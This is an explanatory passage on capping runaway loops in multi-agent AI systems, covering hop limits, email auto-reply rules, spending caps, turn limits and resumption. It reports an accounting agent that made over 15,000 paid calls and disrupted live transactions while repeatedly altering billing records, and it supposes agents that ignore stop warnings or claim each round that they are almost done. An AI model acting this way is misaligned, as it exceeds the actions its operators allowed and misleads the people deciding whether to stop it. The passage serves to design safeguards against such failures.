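Suppose a faulty table in router A sends packets for some address to router B, and B's table sends them back to A. Neither router keeps a record of the packet, so neither can detect the loop. But a packet with a starting hop limit of 64, a common value, disappears after at most 64 routers have handled it. This method adds little overhead because the routers need no shared memory or view of the whole network.

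For a hop limit to work on agent messages, every reply would have to inherit the count from the message it answers. The limit would cap the length of a chain of replies, but not the number of chains. In the channel where three agents each answer every message from the other two, a limit of ten replies in a row still permits 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 replies. Agents that can send copies to several others therefore need a shared budget as well as a hop limit.

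### Holiday replies that answer each other

Email has a closer precedent. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and both turn on automatic replies. One writes to the other just before leaving and gets an automatic reply, which triggers an automatic reply from the first mailbox, and so on. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, sets out rules to prevent this, including the following:

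- An automatic reply should carry a label, "Auto-Submitted", and programs should not reply automatically to messages with that label.
- A program should not send the same absence notice to the same person again for several days. Moore recommends seven.
- An automatic reply should normally go to one recipient. This guards against what Moore calls "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several and each of those triggers several more.
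- No automatic reply may go to an empty return address.

The label works only if the sender's program adds it and the receiver's program looks for it, and not all programs do. The seven-day rule works even if only one mailbox follows it and the other answers everything, because the first sends its notice, receives a reply and stays silent. A company could likewise protect itself from a supplier's agent that never stops writing by limiting how many messages its own agent sends to that supplier about one matter. The limit should count all such messages, not just identical ones, because a language model rarely repeats itself word for word.

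Messages between agents could carry a label stating whether the sender needs a reply. The software could then deliver "I have no further comments" without calling the receiving model. Such a label would suit agents better than a ban on answering automatic messages, since nearly every message between them is automatic and many need an answer. The label would not have stopped Ash and Flux, whose instructions required them to end every message with a question.

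A message between agents would therefore need a task identifier, the number of replies still allowed and a link to the shared budget, as well as the label about replies. Ordinary software should write all of these, because models make mistakes with such details, as the small model did when it misreported version numbers. The agent's software would also have to copy the task identifier to everything the agent does in response to a message. That is difficult when the agents communicate through a file. If the writer wakes the reviewer by saving a draft, no message passes between them, so the saved version has to carry the identifier. Otherwise the reviewer's work looks like a new task and gets a new budget.

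### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

A loop can be expensive even with only one agent. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report on what Mandiant, Google's security company, and Google's threat researchers had observed in the field. A financial services company had an agent that investigated discrepancies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

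Churchill runs a small firm that operates agents and relies on the report rather than the company's records. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) is a news article about the same report.

The figures from this case are useful for judging which limits would have helped, although the case is not evidence that agents drive each other into loops. The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average of $3.33 each. A language model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to respond, so the agent probably launched many calls in each step. If so, a limit on turns would have allowed far more calls than turns. A cap of $500, checked before every call, would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or within about 36 seconds at the average rate.

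Churchill recommends a check of this kind, along with a limit on the rate of calls, and argues that alerts and billing reports come too late. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later. An alarm based on the log rather than the bill could therefore have sounded while the accounting agent was still running.

Even a provider's spending cap can take effect too late. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an overnight bill about thirteen times the customer's $1,400 cap. An attacker had sent more than 60,000 requests with an exposed access key, but a fast agent loop could also overspend before a cap takes effect. The team's own software therefore has to estimate the cost of each call when it happens instead of waiting for the provider's figures.

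A spending cap would not have fully protected the company's data, because the agent could have damaged a record with its first few calls. Churchill suggests that the agent should only have been able to propose corrections, which a person or a separate check would then apply. A circuit breaker would have blocked the failed formatting tool, but the agent could have kept trying other ways to repair the record.

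### What does a forced stop leave behind?

Stopping an agent can also do harm. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that agents often reached the turn limit partway through a series of tool calls. The user then couldn't retrieve a final answer or the last tool's result, although the agents seemed to have completed some of the work. Retrying for one more round produced the same error.

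OpenAI's toolkit lets programmers prepare for this with a function that runs at the turn limit and returns a fallback answer instead of the error. A message that the agent ran out of turns is better than a crash, but it doesn't recover the work. It's safer to save results as the agents work and to warn them before the limit. With a limit of 40 turns, the software could tell the writer and the reviewer at turn 35 to stop editing, save the draft and list the remaining work.

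Agents may ignore such a warning, and a crash or a timeout gives none. The main danger is then a half-finished change. For example, the writer might move a section between files by deleting it from the old one and then adding it to the new one. If the limit comes between these two steps, the section is missing from both files. The writer could avoid this by working on copies, with the software replacing both files together once the move is complete. Payments and emails can't be done on copies first, so the software has to record each action before and after carrying it out. Whoever takes over then knows which actions to check.

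Limits also cut off long tasks that would have succeeded. Suppose a team handles 1,000 tasks. Of these, 20 would loop forever, 49 need between 40 and 100 turns, and the rest need fewer than 40.

| Limit | Turns spent on endless loops | Good tasks cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 40 turns | 800 | 49 |
| 100 turns | 2,000 | 0 |

The higher limit wastes 1,200 more turns but lets 49 more tasks finish, or about 24 wasted turns per additional task. That is worthwhile if a turn costs a few cents, but not if each turn can change a customer's account. Teams can calculate these figures from past runs only if they recorded how many turns the successful runs took.

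### Who decides whether to resume?

If the software can save a run's state, a stopped task need not start from the beginning. OpenAI's toolkit can resume an interrupted run from a saved state, and it works with Temporal, Restate and DBOS, three systems that preserve a program's progress across failures and restarts. But if the software automatically resumes a team with another 40 turns whenever it runs out, the team has no limit on its total turns, just like the pair whose counter restarted at each hand-off.

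Software can safely grant extensions if each one requires measurable progress. Suppose a report fails twelve checks, and the team starts with 40 turns. It gets 20 more only if the number of failed checks has reached a new low since the last grant. That number can reach a new low above zero at most eleven times, so the team can't take more than 40 + 11 × 20 = 260 turns. The rule depends on a fixed list of checks that the agents can't change.

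For tasks without such a measure, somebody outside the loop has to decide whether it should continue. The agents are poor judges of this because they may report after every round that they are almost done. A planner agent could decide if it had a limited reserve of turns to hand out, though it might rely on those same reports. A person making this decision needs to know what the agents have changed, what they have spent and what stopped them. Churchill's firm makes every job end as "shipped, blocked or killed", which at least separates tasks that need help from those that somebody has abandoned.

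More turns help only if nothing else was blocking the work. The accounting agent would probably have begun the same loop again if somebody had restarted it with a new turn budget but left the corrupted value in the ledger.
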